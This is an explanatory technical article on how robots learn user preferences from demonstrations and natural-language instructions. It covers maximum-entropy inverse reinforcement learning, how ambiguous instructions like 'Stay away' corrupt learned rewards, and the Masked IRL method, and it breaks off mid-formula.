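# Robustness of Robot Preference Learning to Ambiguous Natural-Language Instructions

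## How does a robot learn what a person wants?

Robot preference learning is the study of how a robot can learn, from what a person does and says, how that person wants a task done. A programmer can tell a robot arm to carry a cup across a table, but will rarely know how close to a laptop a particular user will tolerate hot coffee, or how long a detour she would accept to keep it away. Users differ on both, so the robot estimates these preferences from the user's demonstrations, pushes on the arm, choices between options and spoken instructions. Speaking is the least work for most people, but spoken instructions tend to leave things out. A learning method is robust to ambiguous instructions if the robot still learns the right preferences.

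A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table. A laptop lies on the table, a person stands beside it, and the user says "Stay away". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) used nearly this scene, in simulation and with a real arm, to test a way of learning from demonstrations and instructions together. The user knows what the arm should stay away from, but the robot has to work it out, and to do that it first needs some way to represent what a person wants.

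### Rewards, features and weights

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant. Hwang and colleagues used 19 numbers for the placement of the robot's hand, the table, the laptop and the person. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through during the task, here one complete path of the mug from start to goal. A reward function is a rule that gives higher scores to trajectories the person prefers. Planning software can use this rule to search for the highest-scoring path, even on tables where the user never taught the robot anything.

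Much of the field builds the score out of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. For a coffee-carrying arm, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, chose the horizontal distances from the hand to the laptop and to the person, the height of the hand above the table, and how upright the mug stays. Write φ(trajectory) for the list of feature values, each added up over all the states on the path. Write w for the preference weights, the numbers that say how much, and in which direction, each feature matters to the person. The linear reward is then

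R(trajectory) = w · φ(trajectory) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

A positive weight on "distance to the laptop" rewards keeping clear of it, a negative weight rewards coming close, and a zero weight means the user does not care. The robot can measure the features but has no direct access to the weights w, so learning a preference means estimating w.

Suppose the arm can take only two paths, and the robot records five states on each. The straight path passes close to the laptop. The curved path bends an average of 20 centimetres away from the laptop and towards the person.

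| Feature (metres, summed over five states) | Straight path | Curved path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Distance to the person | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Distance from the straight line | 0 | 1 | +1 |

For a user who cares only about the laptop, w = (1, 0, 0). The straight path scores 2 and the curved path scores 3.

Adding up weighted features limits the preferences a reward can express. A user may want the mug at least 30 centimetres from the laptop but not care how much farther away it is, and no weight on raw distance can express this. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calls linear rewards too inexpressive for similar reasons, but notes that neural networks, the usual alternative, have many more parameters to estimate. Linear rewards are still used because they have fewer parameters to learn in the limited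 time a person can spend teaching a robot.

### Four kinds of evidence

People reveal their weights in several ways. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all of these can be described as choosing from a set of options, though the person often doesn't think of it as a choice. Each option stands for one or more trajectories that the robot can score.

| Input | In the mug scene | Options the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
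|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The user guides the arm from start to goal | Every path the arm could take | The path itself |
| Physical correction | The user pushes the arm as it moves | Every push available at that moment | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point |
| Preference query | The robot shows two paths and the user picks one | Those two paths | The chosen path |
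| Language | The user says "Stay away from the laptop" | Every instruction she might have given | All paths that fit the words, each equally likely |

The channels differ in how much effort they require from the person and how much information they give the robot. A demonstration provides a lot of information because it singles out one path among all possible ones, but the user has to steer a jointed arm while minding every feature at once. Answering a preference query takes almost no effort but yields at most one bit. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues simulated, demonstrations taught the robot most at the start, when it knew little, and preference queries became the better choice later, for fine-tuning.

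Researchers took longer to treat physical corrections as evidence of what a person wants. The usual controller treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way while the person pushed, then returned to its original plan, so the person had to push again. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that a deliberate push shows the robot that the reward behind its plan is wrong, and they had the robot revise its reward weights during the task. Participants in their user study could teach the arm this way and preferred it to one that did not learn. But pushes are imprecise. A user who means only to lower the mug will probably shift it sideways too, and the robot may then learn a preference about its sideways position that she does not have.

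### From choices to probabilities

People make mistakes, so a single choice does not prove what a person wants. In the standard model, called noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational, people choose a behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so they choose better behaviour more often.

P(choice) = exp(β · R(choice)) ÷ the sum of exp(β · R(option)) over all options

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β approaches infinity, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward.

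With two options the sum has two terms, and dividing through by the numerator leaves

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry rule, named after the two statisticians who published it for paired comparisons in 1952. For the user who cares about the laptop, the curved path scores 3 and the straight path scores 2. With β = 1, she picks the curved path with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability is about 95%. The rule uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change its predictions.

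The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward weights from the user's choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under those weights, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the user gives a demonstration and later a correction, the robot multiplies by the probability of each, as long as the two are independent given the reward.

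For every input except the preference query, the model requires the robot to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. They justify the exponential as the distribution that assumes the least about someone who settles, on average, for a reward within a fixed margin of the best. This treats the person as equally careless about everything, which may not be true of people.

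### Fitting weights to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, usually demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. Most later work in this area builds on the version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). This method seeks a probability distribution over paths under which the average feature values match those of the demonstrated paths. Many distributions meet this condition, so the method chooses the one with maximum entropy, which builds in no preference beyond what the match requires. That distribution is the noisily rational formula with β = 1 and every possible path as an option.

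The last step is to find the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Software starts with a guess. For each feature, it compares the demonstrated total with the total expected under the current weights, then raises the weight if the demonstrated total is higher and lowers it if the total is lower. For example, if the demonstrated paths stay further from the laptop than the current weights predict, the weight on laptop distance goes up. The software repeats these corrections until the demonstrated and expected totals match.

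Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described each route with 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the real one in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

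If the person's reward is linear in the chosen features, the method guarantees that behaviour matching her feature totals is worth as much to her as her own, whatever her true weights are. But this guarantee covers only behaviour in the setting of the demonstrations, and the weights it learns may still be wrong.

### One path, many rewards

Return to the two paths and let the user demonstrate the curved one. She did it to protect the laptop. The robot sees only the path, and at least three explanations fit:

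- She wants the mug away from the laptop: w = (1, 0, 0).
- She wants the mug near the person: w = (0, −1, 0).
- She likes curved paths: w = (0, 0, 1).

Under each set of weights, the curved path scores exactly one point higher than the straight one, so the demonstration has the same 73% probability. The robot can't distinguish between the sets of weights from this one path, however much computation it does.

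Maximum-entropy IRL does not separate them either, but spreads the credit equally among them. Starting from zero weights, both paths are equally likely, the expected totals are 2.5, 3.5 and 0.5, and the gaps to the demonstrated totals are +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. All three weights therefore move by the same amount, at this step and every later one. If the length of w may not exceed 1, a limit that Merker and colleagues also impose, the best fit is about (0.58, −0.58, 0.58). It gives the demonstration a probability of 85%, which is higher than under any of the three simple explanations, including the true one. If the laptop is then directly in the way, with equally long detours on its left and right and a person on the left, a robot with these weights will take the left detour every time and carry hot coffee past the person, even though the user never expressed any wish about people.

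Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the data do not determine the answer. Ziebart and colleagues pointed to the extreme case, in which all weights are zero, every path scores the same, and any demonstration is optimal. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from the known result that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates how much freedom remains in the maximum-entropy setting. For any choice of long-run state values that are zero at the end of the task, some reward function has those values and still produces the same behaviour.

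Varying the environment does help. Cao and colleagues proved that, for the noisy kind of behaviour that maximum-entropy methods assume, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. The two-path table illustrates this. If the person moves to the laptop's side, the detour leads away from both, and the user can demonstrate it again. Under "wants the mug near the person", this second demonstration has a probability of only 27%. If the three explanations started out equally likely, that one drops from a third to about 16%. The other two remain tied at 42% each, and telling them apart would take a demonstration with the laptop moved.

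Demonstrations take time and effort, and few users will rearrange the furniture to vary them. Even varied demonstrations can leave a person's preferences unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a user who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell from this whether she doesn't mind how close the cup comes to the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

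### One reward model that takes instructions

A sentence could replace several demonstrations if the robot can turn it into a reward. For example, "Stay away from the laptop" rules out both the person and the curves as explanations for the demonstrated path.

Early attempts relied on symbolic reward vocabularies that researchers wrote by hand. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) replaced these with a neural network that takes an instruction and a camera view and outputs a reward. They noticed that a reward is often simpler than the behaviour it calls for. For "go to the fruit bowl", the reward can be little more than a fruit bowl detector, which works in any house, whereas a network that maps the instruction directly to movements has to produce a different route for every floor plan.

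They trained one network on all the tasks, using 76 simulated house layouts, ten demonstrations per task and the maximum-entropy objective. The network could identify the task only from the instruction. In houses the network had never seen, planning with the learned reward completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a network trained to copy the best actions directly. This comparison somewhat favours the reward approach, because the planner had an exact model of each house. When an agent had to learn by trial and error with the same learned reward, success fell to 8.0%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rewards carry over to new places better than movements do, as long as the agent can act on the reward competently. A year later, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) introduced a method that learns the reward and the behaviour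 together, and tested it on a standard set of navigation instructions.

This line of work led to the language-conditioned reward model, written r(state | instruction), a single model whose scores depend on the instruction it receives. A trajectory's reward is the sum of these scores over its states, and training works as before, by making the demonstrations that came with each instruction probable. Training a separate model for each user would be difficult because there are so many possible preferences. Hwang and colleagues worked with five features, each of which a user may seek, avoid or ignore. That makes 242 different preferences, leaving out the user who ignores everything. Each separate model would need its own demonstrations, and what the robot learned about laptops from one user would not help with the next. A shared model learns once where the laptop is and what keeping away from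 it looks like, and it can score an instruction that nobody gave during training. It still needs a good deal of data, and with too little it learns coincidences like those in the two-path example.

All of this assumes that the instruction identifies the preference. Fu and colleagues generated their commands from two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y", so each command named its target. Even so, they acknowledged that some commands were ambiguous. One house contained two beds, and the agent had no way to ask which one was meant. Hwang and colleagues identify this assumption of clear instructions as the approach's weakness. The instruction "stay away" doesn't name what to avoid, but a language-conditioned reward model will still return a score for every state.

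## What makes an instruction ambiguous, and what does that do to the learned reward?

An instruction is ambiguous if it fits two or more preferences that would call for different behaviour. Whether "Stay away" is ambiguous therefore depends on the scene. If a laptop is the only thing of value near the mug, the user almost certainly means the laptop. If a person stands right next to the laptop, the user could mean either, but one detour avoids both, so the robot does not need to know which. If the laptop and the person are on opposite sides of the arm, the instruction is ambiguous, because moving away from one means moving towards the other.

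### What the instruction leaves open

The linear reward offers a way to sort ambiguous instructions, because each kind leaves a different part of the reward open.

| Left open | Example | Error in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The object | "Stay away" | Wrong feature: the weight goes on distance to the person instead of the laptop |
| The relation | "Laptop" | Wrong sign: the robot seeks out the laptop instead of avoiding it |
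| Which of several matching objects | "Stay away from the cup", with two cups on the table | Wrong referent: the robot measures the distance to the wrong cup |
| The degree | "Gently" | Wrong size of weight: the robot slows down too little or too much |
| The request itself | "I'm thirsty" | No matching feature: no set of weights expresses the request |

Hwang and colleagues tested referent-omitted instructions, which give the relation but not the object ("Stay close"), and expression-omitted instructions, which name the object but not the relation ("Table"). A missing relation can do more harm than a missing object. When the user wants the robot to keep away from a laptop, a robot that puts the weight on the wrong object ignores the laptop but may still pass it at a safe distance by luck. With the wrong sign on the laptop's distance, the robot prefers the paths the user likes least.

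When several objects match an instruction, the learned weights may be correct, and the robot may only need to know which object is meant. Examples include the simulated house with two beds that Fu and colleagues described, and "Pick the bottle up" said in front of three bottles. Pronouns and loose descriptions add to the possible matches. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) gives the example of "this heavy stuff", said in a kitchen where the phrase could refer to a pot, the ingredients or the sink.

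The degree of a preference is easy to overlook because the instruction sounds complete without it. In the earlier example, the curved path is one unit farther from the laptop than the straight path and adds one unit of detour. Suppose two users both give detours a weight of −1. The first gives distance from the laptop a weight of 0.5, so the curve scores half a point less than the straight path for her. The second gives it a weight of 2, so the curve scores one point more for him. Both could sensibly say "Keep the mug away from the laptop", but she wants the straight path and he wants the curve.

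Indirect requests leave the robot the most to infer. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, point out that a person who hears "I am thirsty" might fetch a cup, a bottle of water or, if there is no bottle, a bowl. Someone who wants to crack walnuts and has no hammer will accept a heavy book. The robot has to know what objects can be used for before preference weights matter. A coffee-carrying arm whose features are three distances and the tilt of the mug has no feature that corresponds to "thirsty". Xu and colleagues have a language model rate instructions and tools on the same 19 scales, so that software can match a request to a suitable tool. They report over 80% success in task planning on 400 test cases, but their test includes no user preferences about how the robot should carry out the task.

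Real instructions can have several gaps at once. "Careful!" gives no object, no relation and no degree.

### Unusual wording is a different problem

"Don't bring that coffee anywhere near the notebook computer" is probably rare in robot training data, but anyone at the table would understand it. A robot that fails here has a gap in its language ability, and more varied training sentences should help. "Stay away" leaves out what to stay away from, so a better grasp of English can't recover it, and the robot needs information from outside the sentence. A practical test for ambiguity is whether an attentive person who sees the scene and has followed the conversation would know what the speaker wants.

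Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measure part of this distinction. They break a task into manipulations, each with three components: an action, an object and a destination. They check whether the instruction omits each component, mentions it in a way that requires looking at the scene, or specifies it directly. Semantic coverage is the share of components that the instruction doesn't omit, and groundedness is the share that it specifies directly.

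Two of the paper's example sentences describe putting a mug and a cup into bins, a task with six components. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" omits both destinations, so its coverage and groundedness are both 4/6. In the other sentence, the mug goes in "the bin on the left" and the cup in the one on the right. This mentions every component, so coverage is 6/6, but groundedness is still 4/6 because the robot has to look to find out which bin is on the left. A robot with a camera can do that by itself, but it can only guess the destinations missing from the first sentence.

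Xu and Wu also asked people to watch demonstrations and write the instruction they would give another person. As the tasks grew, the writers relied more on the scene and compressed several manipulations into one expression, such as "I want the objects sorted by color". The measure is limited for preference learning because it covers what the robot should move and where, but not how. "Put the mug in the left bin" has full coverage but doesn't specify whether the robot may carry the mug over the laptop.

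Mistaking rare wording for ambiguity leads to the wrong fix. Xu and Wu cite several studies in which robots had trouble with instructions that were reworded without changing their meaning, and a robot with that weakness may ask its user a question she has already answered.

### How often do people leave something open?

In the best available count, from Sony's *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues, 2023), an experienced annotator judged 51 of 300 instructions (17%) to be ambiguous. Fifteen volunteers had each written one pick-and-place instruction for each of 20 desk scenes, which contained six to eight household objects. The volunteers knew that the robot had to be able to identify the object from their words.

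That figure includes instructions that were mistaken, such as "Pick up the cat" when the scene contains a dog and no cat. Nishikawa and colleagues counted 31 instructions that fitted more than one object and 24 that described the object wrongly, so four must have had both faults. Only the 31, about 10%, are ambiguous under the definition used here. They also cite a higher count from *Interactively Picking Real-World Objects with Unconstrained Spoken Language Instructions* (2017), where 21% of instructions had more than one possible target.

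Instructions at home could be ambiguous more or less often than these rates. The volunteers at Sony wrote their instructions, had time to think and were trying to be precise, so people who talk while doing something else will presumably leave out more. But a desk with eight objects offers more chances for confusion than a nearly empty table, and a strict annotator may label an instruction ambiguous when a housemate would understand it at once.

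Shorter instructions seem to be riskier. *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018) compared instructions such as "go to the doorway" and "go to the doorway furthest from you". When a minimally worded instruction failed, an ambiguous reference was more likely to be the cause than when a more detailed one failed. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and because the comparison covers only failures, it gives no rate of ambiguity for instructions in general. Jiang and colleagues cite a linguistic count in which about 20% of referring expressions in news text were descriptions, with a higher share in everyday speech, but many descriptions are clear in context.

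All of these counts concern which object or place a person means. There seems to be no published count of how often people leave out the object, the relation or the degree when they tell a robot *how* they want something done. Experiments can test what an ambiguous instruction does to a robot, but they don't fill this gap because researchers usually create the ambiguity themselves. Hwang and colleagues generated their incomplete instructions by a fixed procedure, and both Jiang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had language models write theirs.

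### Damage in training

If two users say the same words but mean different things, a language-conditioned reward model receives contradictory demonstrations under one label. A small constructed example shows that the learned reward can be much worse than a harmless average of the two preferences.

Ana and Ben teach the same robot, and both say only "Stay away". Ana means the laptop, so she has a weight of 5 on distance to the laptop and 0 on distance to the person. Ben means the person, so his weights are reversed. The arm can take three paths. One keeps well clear of the laptop, one keeps well clear of the person, and one is a compromise that keeps a distance c from each.

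| Path | Distance to laptop | Distance to person | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the laptop | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Clear of the person | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | c | c | 5c | 5c |

Both users are noisily rational with β = 1, and each gives the same large number of demonstrations. Because every demonstration carries the same instruction, maximum-entropy IRL fits one pair of weights to all of them. The two weights share a value w by symmetry. The first two paths therefore score w each and the compromise scores 2cw, so the model predicts that people choose the compromise exp((2c − 1)w) times as often as either of the other paths. Fitting finds the w that makes this ratio match the demonstrations.

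With a good compromise (c = 0.9), Ana takes the path clear of the laptop 62% of the time and the compromise 38% of the time, and almost never takes the remaining path. Ben's percentages are the same with the two one-sided paths swapped. In the pooled demonstrations, each one-sided path accounts for 31% of choices and the compromise for 38%, about 1.2 times as many. Solving exp(0.8w) = 1.2 gives w ≈ 0.23.

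The learned reward has the right sign, and the robot will choose the compromise, which gives each user 4.5 out of a possible 5. But the reward is as small as it would be for two people who hardly care, although these two care a great deal. Suppose the robot could also go straight past both the laptop and the person, and that every detour loses one point. The compromise's learned reward is only 0.42 before that deduction, so the robot goes straight.

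Now suppose the compromise is poor, with c = 0.6. Ana takes the path clear of the laptop 88% of the time and the compromise only 12%. The pooled shares are 44%, 44% and 12%, so the compromise is about 0.27 times as frequent as either alternative. Solving exp(0.2w) = 0.27 gives w ≈ −6.6. Because w is negative, the robot has learned to come close when told "Stay away".

This happens because the compromise has a combined distance of 1.2, while the other two paths each have 1.0. People rarely chose the compromise, and a model that must give both distances the same weight can fit those choices only by treating distance as something people dislike. That explanation is false for both Ana and Ben, but it reproduces the pooled choices exactly. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal the error, nor would a test on new choices among the same three paths.

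The error shows up when the robot finds a path it has not seen before. Suppose the new path has distances (1, 1), well clear of both the laptop and the person. Ana and Ben each give it 5 points, the same as their own favourite, and no other path gets 5 from both.

| Path | Ana | Ben | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the laptop (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | −6.6 |
| Clear of the person (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | −6.6 |
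| Compromise (0.6, 0.6) | 3 | 3 | −7.9 |
| Clear of both (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | −13.1 |

The model ranks the new path last. With all four paths available, Ana would choose it 47% of the time, but the model predicts less than 0.1%. A path that brushes past both the laptop and the person, with distances (0, 0), would score 0 and rank first.

The harm from pooling depends on c. The weights are negative whenever c is between 0.5 and about 0.86, so the compromise has to be very good before the pooled weights have the right sign. The example also depends on the reward being linear. A neural network could fit the three pooled shares without penalizing distance, but then the demonstrations would not determine its score for the new path. Fitting Ana's demonstrations on their own would have recovered her exact weights of 5 and 0, which neither model recovers.

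An instruction can also leave out the direction of a preference. If half the users who say "Laptop" want the mug close to it and the other half want it far away, their demonstrations cancel out and the weight on laptop distance goes to zero, so the model learns to ignore the only object they all mentioned. When the instruction doesn't say how strong the preference is, pooling the demonstrations gives a weight in between. For the two users who disagreed about the detour, whose weights on laptop distance were 0.5 and 2, the pooled weight is about 1.2 if the model already knows how much they dislike detours. The robot then takes the curved path for both users, even though one would prefer the straight path.

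Similar ambiguity appeared in real commands collected for *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017), for which people wrote commands to match videos of a simulated robot. When the robot moved a block into a room, some writers didn't mention the block, so their commands were almost identical to commands that sent the robot to that room. The trained model confused the two tasks. Conflicting wording about directions also led it to classify 31% of the commands to go north as commands to go south. The paper suggests having a second group check that each command identifies the video it came from, which would catch ambiguous instructions before they entered the training data. The same check would have helped Ana and Ben's robot, since nobody who read "Stay away" could have said which path it came from.

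### Damage in use

Training a robot only on clear instructions doesn't prepare it for ambiguous ones. Suppose it has learned the right weights for both "Stay away from the laptop" and "Stay away from the person", and a new user says "Stay away". The model has no errors, but its training didn't determine how the robot should respond to this phrase.

The model will produce a reward anyway. In Hwang and colleagues' design, a pretrained language network turns the sentence into a list of numbers. These numbers scale and shift each of the 19 values that describe the scene, and another network computes the reward from the result. Every sentence goes through these steps, and the model has no way to signal that a sentence gives too little information. The reward for "Stay away" may resemble the one for avoiding the laptop, the one for avoiding the person, a blend of the two, or something else, depending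 on which training sentences the language network represents as similar to it.

A robot that detected the ambiguity could do better, even without learning anything more about the user. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the two meanings, laptop and person. If it picks one at random, she gets 5 points half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.5. If it averages the two reward functions, it gets weights of (2.5, 2.5). With c = 0.6, it takes the compromise, which is worth 3 points to her whichever she meant. If the path clear of both is available, it takes that path and earns the full 5.

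These averaged weights come from the same two preferences that produced −6.6 in training, but here the robot works out each preference separately before averaging, which keeps both meanings intact. When it pools the demonstrations first, it has to fit them to a single person, even though no one person would behave like Ana and Ben combined.

Averaging does not always help. The two meanings of "Laptop" average to a weight of zero, which gives the robot no guidance on where to put the mug. If the compromise is worse than c = 0.5, the robot does better by choosing one of the meanings. But errors caused by ambiguity are easier to fix when they arise in use than in training. In use, the user can clarify "Stay away" by adding "from the laptop", and the robot already has the right reward. A robot trained on mixed demonstrations will respond to "Stay away" in the same bad way each time until somebody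 finds the demonstrations and separates them.

### How much do robots lose?

In Nishikawa and colleagues' simulation, the robot completed 31% of the 51 ambiguous instructions, half the rate of about 62% that their totals imply for the rest. When users taught the robot a name for each object and then used that name in the instruction, success on the ambiguous set rose to 63%. Part of the original gap may be an artefact, because the annotator had to guess which object each ambiguous instruction meant, and the robot was counted as failing if it chose a different one.

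Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test with household tasks in a simulator, such as heating a potato and putting it in the sink. A language model wrote a conversation to go before each instruction. The researchers then replaced object names with pronouns and descriptions, so that "a heated potato" became "a heated one". At the mixed level, they changed only the final instruction and left the object names in the conversation. At the implicit level, they kept only the first object name in the conversation. Language-model planners then had to turn each instruction into a sequence of steps. The results below are for LLaMA3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, combined with a planning method called SayCan.

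| Wording | Task completed | Failed to identify the object | Right object, failed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit names | 46.9% | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| Mixed | 30.1% | 38.8% | 31.1% |
| Implicit | 22.1% | 53.9% | 24.0% |

The planner failed more often almost entirely because it lost track of the object. Jiang and colleagues report that success dropped by between 7.4% and 36.9% across the planners they tested. They chose mainly small models that could run on a robot, so success may drop less with larger and newer models.

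An attentive listener, however, would not have found most of these instructions ambiguous, because the conversation contained the answer. The planner failed to use it. The conversation did give the planner some help, since failures at the mixed level rose from 70% to 87% when Jiang and colleagues removed it and left only the instruction. They also found that language models could often work out a reference when asked to do only that. Success at the implicit level rose from 22% to 29% when they added a separate step in which the model rewrote the instruction in plain terms before planning.

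The same study shows that clear but unfamiliar wording can also make a planner fail. Jiang and colleagues kept only tasks that the same planner could complete with the original instructions. After a language model rewrote those instructions in a more conversational style, with every object still named and no conversation attached, the planner completed only 57.7% of the tasks. Some of its earlier successes may have been luck, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is larger than the 25-point difference between explicit and implicit wording, and researchers who didn't separate the two effects could easily attribute both to ambiguity.

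*DAIL* (Xie, Wang et al., 2025) studied what it calls task ambiguity in language-conditioned reinforcement learning, where a robot learns behaviour from recorded attempts and their rewards. In a small test, a simulated agent had to reach one of ten places on a grid. Each instruction was an arbitrary number that stood for one place, and the agent had to learn from the recordings which place each number meant. The researchers increased the number of instructions from 1 to 512. With fewer than 16, the agent usually reached the right place. Beyond that, its success fell sharply, and doubling the network's size didn't solve the problem.

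Every instruction in this test had exactly one meaning, so the experiment contains no ambiguity in the sense used here. As the number of instructions grew from 16 to 512, the total number of recordings stayed at 1,024, so the number per instruction fell from 64 to two. Half of all recordings were failures, so with 512 instructions the agent saw on average one success for each. The result is closer to the problem of unusual wording, where people have many ways of saying the same thing and the robot sees few examples of each.

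DAIL addresses ambiguous instructions in two ways. First, it learns the whole distribution of rewards that each action leads to, while standard methods learn only the average. This matters because two instructions can have the same average but different distributions. For example, one may always lead to half a point, and the other to an even chance of nothing or a full point. Second, DAIL trains the network to match each recorded trajectory with its own instruction and to tell it apart from the others.

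Xie and colleagues support the first part with a theorem about how much data is enough to tell M tasks apart with a probability of error of at most η:

n ≥ C · log(3M²/η) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the method must detect, and C is a constant. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of tasks but quadruples when δ is halved. A similar formula holds for distributions. Because distributions always differ by at least as much as their averages do, Xie and colleagues conclude that learning distributions takes less data. Both formulas give sufficient rather than necessary amounts of data, and the proof bounds their constants only from above, so the argument makes the advantage plausible but doesn't quite prove it.

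In a grid world with about 6,000 tasks, such as "put the yellow key next to a green ball", DAIL succeeded 81.7% of the time on instructions that the agent had not seen in training, compared with 74.1% for the best alternative. The gain was largest for two-object tasks like this one, where success rose from 27.6% to 49.1%. In simulated homes with human-written directions, success on the validation set rose from 52.0% to 56.8%. But DAIL works by telling different instructions apart, and Ana and Ben both said "Stay away". Distinguishing that phrase from others doesn't determine what it means.

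Nishikawa and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Xu and Wu all measured task success or progress, not a learned reward, and Xie and colleagues supplied the rewards themselves. Task success can hide the errors that matter for preferences, since a robot that carries the mug directly over the laptop to its goal has still completed the task. Hwang and colleagues did test whether the learned reward scored the better of two paths higher. They also measured an earlier step, in which a language model turns the instruction into a relevance mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of the scene the instruction concerns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of these masks fell from 0.88 with clear instructions to 0.67 with ambiguous ones.

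## Can a demonstration show what a vague instruction meant?

A vague instruction and a single demonstration can each fit several preferences, but often only one preference fits both. In the two-path example, the demonstration could show a preference for staying away from the laptop, staying near the person, or taking curved paths. "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the person or the table, so only staying away from the laptop fits both.

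Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues published at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, uses this overlap. A language model fills in what the instruction leaves out, based on the demonstration. A language model then marks which parts of the scene the clarified instruction concerns, and training penalizes any reward that depends on the other parts.

### Completing the instruction

The language model receives a description of the task, the user's instruction, and two trajectories with the same start and goal. One is the demonstration, and the other is the shortest path, which represents what the robot would do for a user with no preferences. Each trajectory is a table with 19 numbers for each of 21 moments. The model has to output a command that explains why the user departed from the shortest path. If the user said "Stay away" and the demonstration is farther from the laptop than the shortest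 path, the output should be "Stay away from the laptop". If the user said only "Laptop", the model has to add the relation, either "stay close to" or "stay away from".

Hwang and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to write one or two commands in the user's own wording, with each object allowed in only one of them. The prompt also contains advice for this scene. For example, a path that rises high above the table and passes over the laptop counts as staying away from the table, because the laptop is flat and only horizontal distance from it matters.

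They took the idea of contrasting two paths from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which addresses a different problem. If a robot's list of features lacks the one the user cares about, no choice of weights can express her preference. The paper's method, ALGAE, starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. It fits weights to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL, computes the best path under those weights, and shows a language model this path next to a demonstration. The language model names a feature that would explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The robot adds the feature, refits the weights, and repeats this until its best path resembles the demonstration.

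In one test, Peng and colleagues had a simulated arm carry coffee to goals that did not appear in the demonstrations, and scored its paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When the missing feature was the distance to the laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90, while a language model that proposed features from the task description alone scored 0.53. The contrast therefore gave the language model information that common sense did not, but it helped less when the missing feature was the distance to the person (0.66 against 0.54). The researchers also used the true features to decide when to stop adding new ones, and a robot in someone's home would not have that information.

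Masked IRL always compares the demonstration with the shortest path, which is simpler to use because the robot can compute it before learning anything. ALGAE compares the demonstration with the robot's current best path, which changes as the robot learns. Once the robot avoids the laptop, any remaining difference points to a second preference, such as keeping the mug low, whereas Masked IRL has to find both preferences in one comparison.

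### Marking what matters

Three of the 19 numbers give the position of the robot's hand, nine give its rotation, six give the positions of the person and the laptop (three each), and one gives the height of the table. A language model, this time GPT-4o, turns the completed command into a relevance mask with one entry for each number. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask has ones for the positions of the hand and the laptop and zeros for everything else.

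"Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" have the same mask, because a mask marks which objects matter but not whether the robot should be near them or far from them. Masking can therefore keep a reward from depending on the wrong object, but it can't correct a wrong sign. The sign has to come from the completed command and the demonstrations that go with it.

The mask also doesn't single out distance as the thing to measure. The hand's position is relevant to every preference about distance, so even with a perfect mask, the reward could depend on that position alone. If the laptop was on the right in every demonstration, the robot might learn that the mug belongs on the left half of the table. Demonstrations with the laptop in different places are still needed to rule this out.

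### Penalizing the wrong dependence

The third step changes how the reward model learns. If a number is irrelevant, changing it should not change the reward. During training, the software therefore adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes the model for any change in its score:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | instruction) − r(s | instruction)|

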